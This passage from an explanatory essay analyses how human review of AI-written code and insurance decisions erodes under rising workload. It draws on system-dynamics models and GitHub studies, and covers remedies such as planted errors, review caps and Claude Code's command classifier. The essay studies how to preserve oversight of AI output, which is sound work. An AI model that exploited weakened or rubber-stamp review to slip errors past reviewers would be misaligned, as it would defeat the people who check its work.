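A loss of skill can cause a collapse with no increase in volume. If κ falls to 3, reviewers who spend 34 minutes on each change catch 81% of the errors instead of 89%. To catch as many as before, they would need 45 minutes per change, and the team would need 512 hours a week. With only 400 hours, it stops checking in week 11. A smaller fall in κ, of about 18%, would also be enough because it takes the limit below 600.

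If skill fades gradually, the team could lose its safety margin while the volume and the error rate stay the same. Someone looking for the cause of the collapse would find no recent change to explain it.

Halving the AI system's error rate raises the limit by only 41%, to 945 changes a week. If the company responds by doubling the volume to 1,200, the system makes the same 60 errors a week as before, but reviewers have to look for them among twice as many changes. They stop checking in week 4. To sustain 1,200 changes a week, the error rate would have to fall by about two thirds, to 3.5%.

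Customers may not benefit from the more accurate system if the company uses it to raise the volume to the new limit. At the limit, the share of changes with an escaped error is 1/(κR), which is 2.5% here and does not depend on p. Because the more accurate system's limit is at a higher volume, the number of errors that escape there is 24 a week, up from 17 with the original system.

Sudden collapse also depends on repairs being slow. If each repair takes three hours, κRp is only 1.2, so the team loses little time by skipping checks. At 700 changes, it would then miss about eight errors a week and remain at that level. The model's warning therefore applies better to work where errors are slow to repair than to work where a quick correction is enough.

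### Relaxing the model's assumptions

The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every escaped error comes back.
- It comes back within a week, to the team that missed it.
- The company hires nobody.
- No automated check catches errors.
- Reviewers spread their time evenly over all changes.

If only half of the escaped errors came back, the team would have half as many repairs, and the limit would rise to 945 changes a week. At 700 changes, about nine errors would escape each week, and half of them would never be repaired. The team would be more stable only because customers were living with the unrepaired errors. Sending repairs to another department would protect the reviewers' hours in the same way.

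A longer delay slows the decline but doesn't change the limit. If errors took four weeks to come back instead of one, then at 700 changes a week, checking would stop in week 41. With the 26-week delay from the insurance example, it would stop in week 261, five years after the volume rose.

Real teams can also spend more hours on review. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describe spending more time on review and less on writing code. In the model, an extra 20 hours a week from the start would make 700 changes sustainable, but 800 changes would need an extra 77. The developers worry that growing output will use up whatever time they add.

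According to Rudolph and Repenning, adding people moves a tipping point but does not remove it. The review team could, however, remove its tipping point if it had more than 600 hours for 600 changes, which would take at least 50% more reviewers. It could then repair every error even if it had caught none, so it would always have some time left for checking.

Reviewers who can tell which changes are risky can achieve more in the same time. If they could see at a glance which half of the changes contained all the errors, they could skip the other half and spend twice as long on each risky change, which would raise the limit to about 1,040. Real warning signs are less reliable, so the gain would be smaller.

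Automated checks could help even more. A test that removed half the errors before review would raise the limit to 945, as a better AI system would. However, the test would probably catch the easy errors and leave the difficult ones. If κ fell to 3 as a result, the limit would be about 850.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software teams in much more detail, with AI agents that also write tests, review code and fix bugs. New code goes through automated tests, then an AI code review, then a security audit. Herbold searched for the cheapest team that could keep up with the work in each of 432 scenarios. Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost, and 61% of the spending on agents went to finding bugs. The agents' capability mattered more than their price, partly because better agents' output took less work to check and repair.

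People in these teams remained busy. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spent a median of 88 to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. But Herbold looked for well-designed teams, while the review team in this model never changes its rule.

Herbold's developers also differ from the review team in that they supervise the agents and review proposed designs first, and fix bugs in the time that remains. Suppose the review team also put checking first at 700 changes a week, and kept each check at 34 minutes. It would still catch 89% of the errors, but checking would leave only eight hours a week for repairs that need 74. The repair backlog would grow by almost seven errors a week. The team would still be overloaded, but its manager would see a growing list of known errors from the first week.

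## What studies of code review show, and how far they test the models

A pull request is a proposed change to a program. In code review, other developers read the change, comment on it, and approve it or ask for corrections before anyone merges it into the program.

Software development offers the best record of how review changes over time. The code-hosting site GitHub stores each pull request with its author, reviewers, comments and the time of every step, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months and see whether anyone later had to fix a change they approved. Reviews of insurance claims, by contrast, rarely leave a public record. But GitHub's records don't show what reviewers read, and AI agents have submitted pull requests in large numbers only since 2025.

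### How often people review agents' code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Other AI agents alone reviewed about 23%, and a person took part in reviewing 16%.

People's pull requests often go unreviewed too. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, against 34.5% of people's. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. In the remaining projects, 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, so the overall figure depends heavily on which projects the sample includes.

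People's behaviour in these reviews differed more. People worked without AI reviewers on 25.2% of reviewed pull requests by other people, but on only 8.1% of those by agents. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% of human comments on people's work.

Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, even if someone read it carefully and approved it. This could matter a lot, because at a company described below, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment.

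*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on the full history of 2,860 projects. In mid-2025, these projects merged more than half of their agents' pull requests without human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for people's pull requests had held steady at about 14%. Developers seem to have merged much of the agents' work unchecked at first, then begun to review it about as often as people's work.

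But the same data can support the opposite conclusion about independent review. The table shows who reviewed the average project's merged pull requests over the whole period.

| Human reviewers | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

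A developer who starts an agent and then reads its code could count as an independent reviewer, because the developer did not write the code. On that count, 65.5% of agents' pull requests received independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the developer counts as the author instead, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. Which count is better depends on the purpose of the review, since the developer may well spot a coding mistake but is less likely to notice that they asked the agent for the wrong thing.

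*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference of this kind. When an agent's own account opened a pull request, a person other than its creator almost always responded before the project merged it. Among merged pull requests that a person had opened with an agent's help, 79% had no comments or reviews from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those made without AI.

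Contributors who had written none of a project's existing code received the least scrutiny when they used AI, and projects merged their changes after an average of about four hours. Gao and colleagues suggest that these changes may have been easy. Some of the apparent newcomers may also have been established developers, because the researchers did not link accounts belonging to the same person.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

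Review counts don't show whether individual reviewers are becoming less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents between January and July 2025. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, 11,429 reviews in all.

Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because pull requests waited longer in queues rather than because reviewers spent longer reading them.

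Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, had too much to review, or stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

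This argument is weak because if the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more and comment less even if they read every line as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time and acknowledge that better code would make the extra approvals reasonable.

The researchers could rule out a general increase in leniency, because the approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against better agents as the explanation. But reviewers gain experience over time, and half of these reviewers had 17 or fewer reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

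A follow-up on the same data also complicates the case for habit. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, measured the variety of words in reviewers' comments, how often they referred to specific code, and whether they asked for changes. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but none of these measures declined, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words.

Individual reviewers can become less careful while projects review more of their agents' work. Suppose a project reviews 50% of its agents' changes and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in them. Review then catches 30% of all errors. If the project later reviews 88% of the changes but reviewers catch only 40% of the errors in them, review catches 35% of all errors, so the project is slightly better protected even though each review is worse. These detection rates are invented, since none of the studies measured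 them.

The GitHub studies by Yu et al., Duma et al. and Gao et al. also overlap, because all three used AIDev, a dataset that covers five coding agents, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate samples.

### A company that asked for twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record from inside a company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The engineers roughly reached the target after ten months.

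The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. AI reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
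| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful work and to have dealt with the rest quickly. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with a reviewer's comment still rose by about two thirds. But there were also about nine times as many that no person had reviewed.

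This resembles the loop in which a backlog shortens checks, and excessive trust in AI explains it less well. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that people were equally likely to review those labelled as AI-written and those that were not. The AI-written ones also received slightly more comments from people and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Part of the fall in human review also came from the company's decision to start sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

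He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many fixes from the same author. But these measures miss slow damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. The number of bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, while pull requests as a whole grew an estimated 1.8 times. They could not tell whether the fixes concerned old errors or new ones, so the company may have been clearing up old problems or entering a firefighting loop.

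Other company figures suggest a similar pattern but are harder to assess. In *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, Greiler writes that the software company Salesforce reported about 30% more code, while the time spent reviewing its largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Salesforce took this as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage properly with every change. Greiler also cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which pull requests merged without review rose by about 31%. Greiler warns that such figures often come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

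### When AI reviewers join

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. It compared each project before it used AI reviewers, after it adopted reviewers based on language models, and after it adopted AI agents that can also run tools and look up the context of a change. In two of the three groups of projects, decisions became faster after the projects adopted agents, by 2.5 and 4.5 days per thousand lines of code. Decisions did not become faster in the third group, which had adopted the earlier AI reviewers quickly and heavily.

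Review quality did not improve by the researchers' measure, a count of warning signs such as very large changes, missing descriptions, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Since AI reviewers arrived, 78% to 94% of pull requests with an AI reviewer had at least one warning sign, compared with 69% to 76% of those reviewed only by people.

Most of this difference came from the sign about relying on one reviewer. A project that sends every pull request to the same AI tool triggers this sign even if people review as carefully as before. Relying on one tool may be a weakness, because the tool will miss the same sort of error every time, but the measure does not show that more errors escaped.

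In review conversations that an AI agent began or that involved several agents, an agent usually summarised the change and a person then replied with a single short comment. In one case the person could not reproduce the bug but thought the fix looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it. Zhong and colleagues see such summaries as a useful starting point for people, but fluent summaries could equally make it easier to approve a change without inspecting it.

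### Errors that come back after merging

If weaker review lets more errors through, some of them should lead to later fixes. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that corrected an earlier one within 30 days. They used an AI model to judge whether each candidate fixed the earlier change, and people agreed with 90% of a sample of the fixes it identified.

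About 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix. Over a shared period, the rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agents may have written worse code, or reviewers may have let more of the agents' errors through. The count leaves out errors that nobody noticed within a month.

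Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so at least some feedback in software arrives much sooner than the 26 weeks in the insurance example. The agent that wrote the original change submitted 69.6% of the fixes, while people submitted 27.4%. By contrast, people made most of the repairs to logging code described earlier.

In the worked model, each escaped error takes reviewers ten hours to repair. If agents made 70% of the repairs and these took no human time, reviewers would spend an average of three hours per repair, and the team would no longer collapse at 700 changes a week. In practice, the saving would be smaller, because somebody has to notice the error, ask the agent for a fix and review the result. But a model that assumes people make all the repairs will still overstate the danger of collapse.

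### A causal map drawn from developers' opinions

Because repository studies disagree, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by the team that analysed 2,860 projects, looks for causes. The team sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions about code review, had an AI model label the claims in them, and built a causal map from the labels by hand. The map connects 26 factors through 67 relationships. In 64 of these, an increase in one factor raises or lowers another, while the direction of the other three is disputed.

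The map starts at the top with features of AI-written code, such as its volume, its polished appearance and the lack of a human author who can explain it. It ends at the bottom with results such as code quality, security and waiting time. Most paths between them pass through the depth of review and the reviewers' skill.

Several feedback loops involve these two factors. A heavier load makes reviews shallower, and reviewers learn less from shallow reviews, so their later reviews are less effective. More time spent reviewing also leaves less time for writing code, which weakens the coding skill that review depends on. Developers who merge code they do not understand build up "comprehension debt", a growing gap in their knowledge of their own program, which makes the next change harder to judge.

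Comprehension debt is a useful addition to the loops in the earlier sections. Reviewers can keep their general ability but become less familiar with the program, so an hour of checking catches fewer errors. In the worked model, this would appear as a fall in κ.

The loops can also improve review. A reviewer who distrusts polished code reads it closely, learns from what they find and reviews the next change better. The map's central claim is therefore that the team, rather than AI, determines whether review improves or declines, through its reviewers' expertise and the way it organises the work. For example, requiring human approval for every change may lengthen the wait, while requiring it only for risky changes may shorten it.

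*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this view in a survey of 239 practitioners. Respondents said that their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer for it. They said that AI authorship alone did not lead them to reject a change. Teams can influence all of these conditions. However, the survey recorded only what people said they would do.

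The claim that the team decides whether review declines is hard to test as it stands. If review declines at one company and holds up at another, a researcher can always find some difference in practice afterwards to explain it. A proper test would record the practices first and then predict which teams' review will decline. The claim may also overstate how much control teams have. At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set the target, and no single team could have stopped the total volume from tripling.

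The map is based on opinions, many of them from enthusiasts, critics and companies with products to sell, and AI may have written some of the texts. The paper presents the map as a proposed explanation and does not use it to predict. The paper suggests that future work could draw on system dynamics, which would add the delays that the map lacks. This would also require numbers for all the relationships in the map, and very few exist.

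### What erosion models leave out

The largest gap is in measurement. Nobody has measured how fast the review standard falls in AI review or how κ changes over time, and none of the code review studies measured the detection rate. When modellers have estimated a rate, as Park and colleagues did for forgetting, they have often fitted it to a single decline, which some value of the rate was bound to match.

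Different mechanisms can also produce the same curve. In Yu and colleagues' data, approvals rose from about 28% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42% in the last. The follow-up found that a straight line described the rise better than sudden jumps. This doesn't rule out a tipping point, because an average over many people can hide one.

The average approval rate would also rise steadily from 28% to about 42% if four fifths of reviewers never changed and the others each switched, at a random moment, from approving 28% of pull requests to approving all of them. If the approval rates of the unchanging reviewers varied only by chance, and a fifth of all reviewers showed no change, 50% of reviewers would seem to approve more over time and 30% would seem to approve less. Yu and colleagues found that 52% approved more and 28% approved less.

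A small shift in most reviewers would also fit the data. A company should look at its workload or standards if the drift is general, but if only a few people's reviewing has collapsed, it should find out who they are.

Another difficulty is that much of the theory comes from factories and product development. A defective engine tends to come back to the company that made it, and the repairs take up its engineers' time. An AI error may stay hidden, or a customer may live with it. Such errors create little repair work, so review can become useless without the overload the models predict.

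AI systems also improve faster than the models allow for. Repenning's simulated company spends two years on each product, and the worked model keeps the error rate at 10% indefinitely. At the company studied by He and colleagues, three new versions of the underlying AI model became available between September 2025 and February 2026. A decline in review that takes a year may therefore span several systems with different error rates.

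A modest improvement in the AI system can change the outcome. In the worked model, a team with 700 changes a week stops checking in week 11. If a new version cut the system's error rate from 10% to 8% at the start of week 9, the team would recover and settle at about ten escaped errors a week, but if that version arrived in week 10, the team would still stop checking. To forecast the outcome in week 1, one would have to predict the new version's release date to within a week.

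### When less human checking is enough

A fall in human checking is not a loss if the AI system makes fewer errors or an automated check catches more of them, but erosion models usually treat it as one. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, for instance, the classifier did far better than people.

At the company with the doubled target, the share of pull requests with written comments from people fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. If people who comment catch 60% of the errors in a pull request, those who approve silently catch none, and AI reviewers catch errors independently of people, the AI reviewers need to catch only about 18% of the errors in the pull requests they review for the share that escapes to stay the same.

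But the company also merged about three times as many changes. To keep the total number of escaped errors from rising, the AI reviewers would have to catch about 91% of errors, assuming that the error rate before review did not change. If each error affects only the users of one new feature, it may be acceptable for the total to grow in proportion to the number of changes, because users also gain more features. The total matters more if any error could expose the whole customer database.

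The assumption of independence also favours the AI reviewer, because a model that reviews its own code may repeat its own misunderstanding. In the sample for *3100 Opinions*, some practitioners reported that automated review caught real defects across several files, while others said that it caught style issues and missed errors that appear only under heavy use.

There is some evidence that projects already save human attention for riskier changes. In projects that merge some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The share varied much less for people's pull requests, from 8% to 14%. However, skipping review of changes to tests is not always safe, because a faulty test can let later errors through.

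### The case for using the models anyway

Defenders of system dynamics, including Sterman, accept that these models cannot predict when a particular team will fail. They consider the models useful for identifying structures to look for, such as reviewers who also have to repair the errors they missed, or managers who raise the load before the effects of the last increase are visible.

This is a reasonable defence. An engineer can see that a building has no fire escape without knowing when a fire will start. At the company with the doubled target, the models are useful for working out what to ask beyond the count of merged pull requests, such as who makes the additional bug fixes and whether those people are also the reviewers.

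This defence has limits, because no result could count against a model if the modeller can explain stable review as a strong balancing loop and declining review as a strong reinforcing one. The model must therefore rule out some result, even if it does not predict a date. For example, a model in which the review standard falls rules out an immediate return to longer checks when the workload drops, whereas Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model requires one.

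### Observations that would separate erosion from sensible reallocation

An organisation reallocates review sensibly when it moves people's attention to where it does the most good. Greiler makes a similar distinction, calling the removal of human review a strategy only if the team has replaced what review provided, including independent verification and a shared understanding of the system, and surrender if it has not.

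The approval log looks much the same in both cases, but other observations should differ.

| Observation | If review is eroding | If attention has moved sensibly |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of known errors in the changes people still review | Falls over time in the same reviewers | Stays level or rises, because people have fewer changes to check |
| Changes that people skip | Include more and more risky ones as the load grows | Remain mostly low-risk |
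| Checks after the workload falls | Stay short | Lengthen where the risk justifies it |
| Serious errors found later in changes no person reviewed | More common than in reviewed changes of similar risk | About equally common |
| Origin of the change | Nobody can say when people stopped checking | Someone decided it after testing the alternative |

The detection rate is the most informative measure, and a medium-sized team could feasibly track it over a year. If 30 reviewers each received one planted error a week, in a change that cannot reach customers, the 390 planted errors per quarter would usually be enough to reveal a drop of about nine percentage points between the first quarter and the last. In the worked model, each reviewer already meets about six real errors a week, so one more would not make errors much more common.

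Following the same people matters because a team's average can fall when experienced reviewers leave, even if nobody becomes less careful. To learn why detection falls, the organisation could also halve the workload of randomly chosen reviewers after six months. If their detection recovers within a few weeks, time pressure was probably the cause. Otherwise, a lower standard, habit or lost skill is more likely. Testing the reviewers on changes they assess without AI could help identify lost skill.

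Some of the planted errors should have the same range of difficulty all year, so that any change in detection reflects the reviewers. Others should be copies of errors that the current version of the AI system has recently made, because a better system may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot. If reviewers keep catching the first group but miss more of the second, they are as careful as before, but the errors have become too hard for their checks to catch.

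## Measures to keep review working, and which loop each acts on

A measure that weakens one loop can leave another running. For example, giving reviewers more time for each check may help little if they no longer expect to find errors. The table shows which loop each measure acts on and which it would probably leave untouched.

| Measure | Loop it mainly weakens | Loop it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
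| Limit the number of items that enter review | A backlog shortens checks | Reviewers who find few errors look less closely |
| Protect slack and preventive time | Repairs crowd out prevention | Reviewers who rely on AI lose skill |
| Plant known errors | Reviewers who find few errors look less closely | A backlog shortens checks |
| Schedule practice without AI | Reviewers who rely on AI lose skill | A backlog shortens checks |
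| Ask people for fewer, more consequential approvals | Workarounds hide a shortage of review time | Managers add to the load after each success |
| Impose legal duties | None directly, but neglecting review becomes more costly | All of them, if nobody measures detection |

### Limiting what enters review

Naito argues that hiring alone cannot rescue a review system whose load grows by a constant percentage each year. The load compounds, while an institution that trains about the same number of new reviewers every year adds capacity in a straight line. However much spare capacity it starts with, the load eventually overtakes it. If capacity starts at s times the load and stays fixed while the load grows at an annual rate g, this takes

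log(s) / log(1 + g) years

If its workload grows 30% a year, an office with twice the capacity it needs can keep up for 2.6 years. Doubling its capacity adds another 2.6 years, and doubling it again adds the same amount at twice the cost. Hiring enough to add a tenth of the original capacity every year extends the first 2.6 years to 3.9.

Halving the growth rate to 15% multiplies the time left by about 1.9, and stopping growth removes the deadline, so Naito prefers measures that act on growth. But by the same formula, halving growth adds more time than doubling capacity only if the office starts with more than about 2.2 times the capacity it needs. An office already at its limit gains nothing from slower growth until it adds people or cuts the load.

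An insurer can limit inflow simply by choosing which claims its AI system drafts. Naito is concerned with patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit, and proposes a design with three parts:

- **A score.** A computer estimates the work in each submission from features it can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. With equal weights, an application with twice the usual number of all three scores 8.
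- **A cap on hours.** Reviewers spend at most a fixed time on review each week, say 100 hours, and unfinished work waits.
- **A cost for exceeding the limits.** Anyone who submits too many items, or very heavy ones, has to spend their own time on each extra submission.

Nobody judges the content of a submission before admitting it, because an AI judge could be wrong and a human one would use up the hours the cap is meant to protect. Naito illustrates the third part with a wait at an office that checks the submitter's identity. A submission that scores eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. Naito uses this example only to show that such a burden is possible, and does not recommend it because it would be hard on disabled people and those who live far away.

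In 100,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, load overtook capacity after a median of five years with hiring and training alone, and after eight with the full design. However, Naito had no data to calibrate the ranges for these assumptions. For example, the main simulations assume that the work per submission grows by 10 to 40% a year, but there is no direct evidence that it is growing. If submitters learn to word their submissions to get around the score within about six years, the full design outlasts hiring and training alone in fewer than half of the simulations. Naito thinks they might learn within one or two years.

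The cap also protects reviewers' time without shortening the queue. In the median simulation, half of all demand exceeds capacity by year 10 even with the full design, compared with 82% without it, so somebody still has to decide who waits.

### Caps at conferences and a preprint server

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. Its programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, because AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions, though authors can ask for an exception. STOC received 1,665 papers, according to its public list, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members.

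STOC's submissions more than doubled in one year with a limit in place. This does not show that the limit failed, because nobody knows how many submissions would have arrived without it. But a limit per author lets the total grow with the number of authors, whereas Naito assumes in the main simulations that a limit stops volume at twice its starting level.

Other caps have similar gaps. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap and reports 40,363 submissions in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. About 42,000 arrived in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit applies only to the person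 who submits, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large groups to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

The machine learning conference ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. It also allows each author only one paper none of whose authors is qualified to review for the conference. ICLR acknowledges that this second limit gives qualified researchers a reason to lend their names to papers they did not work on.

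A limit on the number of items can also make each one bigger. After the European Patent Office began charging extra in 2008 for long lists of claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research Naito cites. A software team that limited the number of pull requests would probably receive larger ones, which are harder to check.

STOC's call for papers also requires authors to record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining each paper. This rule may discourage mass submission better than the limit does, because each extra paper takes up a person's time, as in Naito's design, and that time produces a video reviewers can use.

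### Protecting slack and preventive time

Slack is time without planned work, which lets a team absorb a busy week without shortening its checks. The insurance team in the first example has neither slack nor time for prevention.

Suppose the team reserves 20 hours a week for prevention. The time for each check falls from 15 minutes to just under 14, so reviewers miss more errors at first. Suppose also that each week of preventive work lowers the AI system's error rate by 1% of its current level. As before, missed errors take 26 weeks to come back and five hours each to repair.

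| Week | Error rate of the AI system | Errors missed per week | Complaints per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| 14 | 4.4% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 27 | 3.9% | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 40 | 3.4% | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 53 | 3.0% | 6.6 | 9.2 |

Results worsen first because preventive work immediately shortens the team's checks, while its benefit builds up slowly. Complaints lag behind errors, which makes the improvement harder to see. They peak in week 27, when reviewers already miss fewer errors than before the change. A supervisor who cancelled the preventive work then would be reacting to errors from week 1.

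The supervisor might also be right to cancel the preventive work. If it achieves nothing, checks settle at about 13 minutes and reviewers miss about 12 errors a week. In week 27, the supervisor cannot tell from complaints alone whether the work is effective, but can tell from the AI system's error rate if somebody measures it by rechecking a sample of drafts.

The best evidence for protected time comes from industrial plants such as the Lima refinery, where managers accepted higher maintenance costs at first and breakdowns later fell. No comparable trial exists in AI review.

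Protected hours are also easy to take away. A supervisor who sees reviewers with time to spare may raise the volume, which restarts the capability trap. An organisation can reduce this temptation by finishing preventive work before it expands its use of AI. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, recommend a strict version of this for the police, with no operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks. They argue that once a force depends on a system, the pressure to keep using it will crowd out the evaluation. Such a pause gives up any benefits the system would have brought, so a milder rule may suit an insurer, such as adding no new type of claim until the error rate on the last one has fallen to an agreed level.

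### Planting known errors

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for more than two decades. Software on the X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it.

Planted threats may also improve detection, as well as measure it. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new American screeners on simulated bags. The screeners caught a larger share of threats when half of the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. After a session with frequent threats and feedback on their answers, they also did better on rare threats than at the start. Extra practice may explain part of the improvement, and the researchers did not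 follow the screeners into their jobs.

Planting errors has a similar benefit in the earlier model, where reviewers judge the AI system by the errors they find. When the system improved to 15 errors per 1,000 drafts, those reviewers gradually stopped checking and missed all 15. If someone planted five more errors among the 1,000 drafts and reviewers counted them like any others, the reviewers would keep checking and catch about 72% of all errors, missing only about four of the 15 real ones. Reviewers who learn which errors were planted might leave them out of their estimate, but they would still have reason to check carefully, because the next draft could be a test.

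Naito suggests that managers plot reviewers' error rates against their workload, set the workload below the point at which errors begin to rise, and use planted errors to notice any later decline. This faster feedback weakens the loop in which managers overload reviewers.

Checking twenty planted errors a week takes the insurance team about five hours, or less than 2% of its time. Somebody also has to write realistic errors, vary them, and withdraw every one that passes review before it reaches a patient. Withdrawing them is the riskiest step, because a planted refusal that reached a patient would harm them.

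A good score can mislead if the planted errors are unlike the real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, especially if their pay depends on the score, and then look for typical test errors instead of reading the draft. A planted threat also tests only the step at which it appears. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. In at least one case the device was taped to the investigator's body, so artificial images of bags could not have revealed the weakness. Similarly, errors planted in an insurance draft test whether reviewers read the draft, but not whether the patient's file is complete.

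### Scheduling practice without AI

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, recommends that people who work with AI practise regularly without it, just as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. It recommends that organisations require this practice rather than leave it to individuals.

The analogy is plausible, but the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists both kept doing some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell. If deskilling caused the decline, some regular work without AI was not enough to prevent it.

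No one knows how much practice reviewers need either. In Park and colleagues' model of skill and delegation, people would have to do about three quarters of their tasks by hand to keep a skill of 0.8 out of 1, which would defeat the purpose of buying the AI system. The figure is probably far too high for reviewers, because they also get some practice from checking drafts.

An insurer could start by having reviewers handle a tenth of its claims by hand, then adjust that share according to how well they detect planted errors. At the earlier figures of 24 minutes per claim by hand and 18 with AI, handling 100 claims a week this way would take about ten extra hours. To get more from that time, the insurer could have the AI system draft decisions on the same claims without showing them to the reviewers. When the two decisions differ, a colleague can find out which was wrong. The team then gets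 practice and an independent estimate of the AI system's error rate from the same work.

A busy team is likely to drop practice without AI first, because reviewers clear claims more slowly that way. If the supervisor insists on practice without reducing the number of claims, reviewers will have less time for their other checks, and the backlog loop will get stronger. Practice also has to include difficult claims, because reviewers who decide only routine ones by hand will keep the skill they need least.

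### Fewer approvals, with automated checks for the rest

An organisation can have an automated checker review small actions so that people review only the decisions that matter. This should reduce both habituation and the need for workarounds.

The clearest example is auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, where a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

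It can be hard to tell in advance which decisions are high-stakes. In an example from Relins and Birks, an AI summary of a police incident looks like routine administration until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. Many small uses of AI can also add up to a large influence on what a police force knows. An organisation therefore has to track where each output goes and have people check a random sample of the outputs it considers unimportant.

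The time saved can also create more work for reviewers later in the process. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive anyway. If the mode itself caused the same increase at the software company in the worked model, reviewers there would receive 750 changes a week instead of 600, more than they can sustain. Automating small approvals therefore helps only if someone also monitors the workload from the remaining approvals.

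### Testing the automated checker

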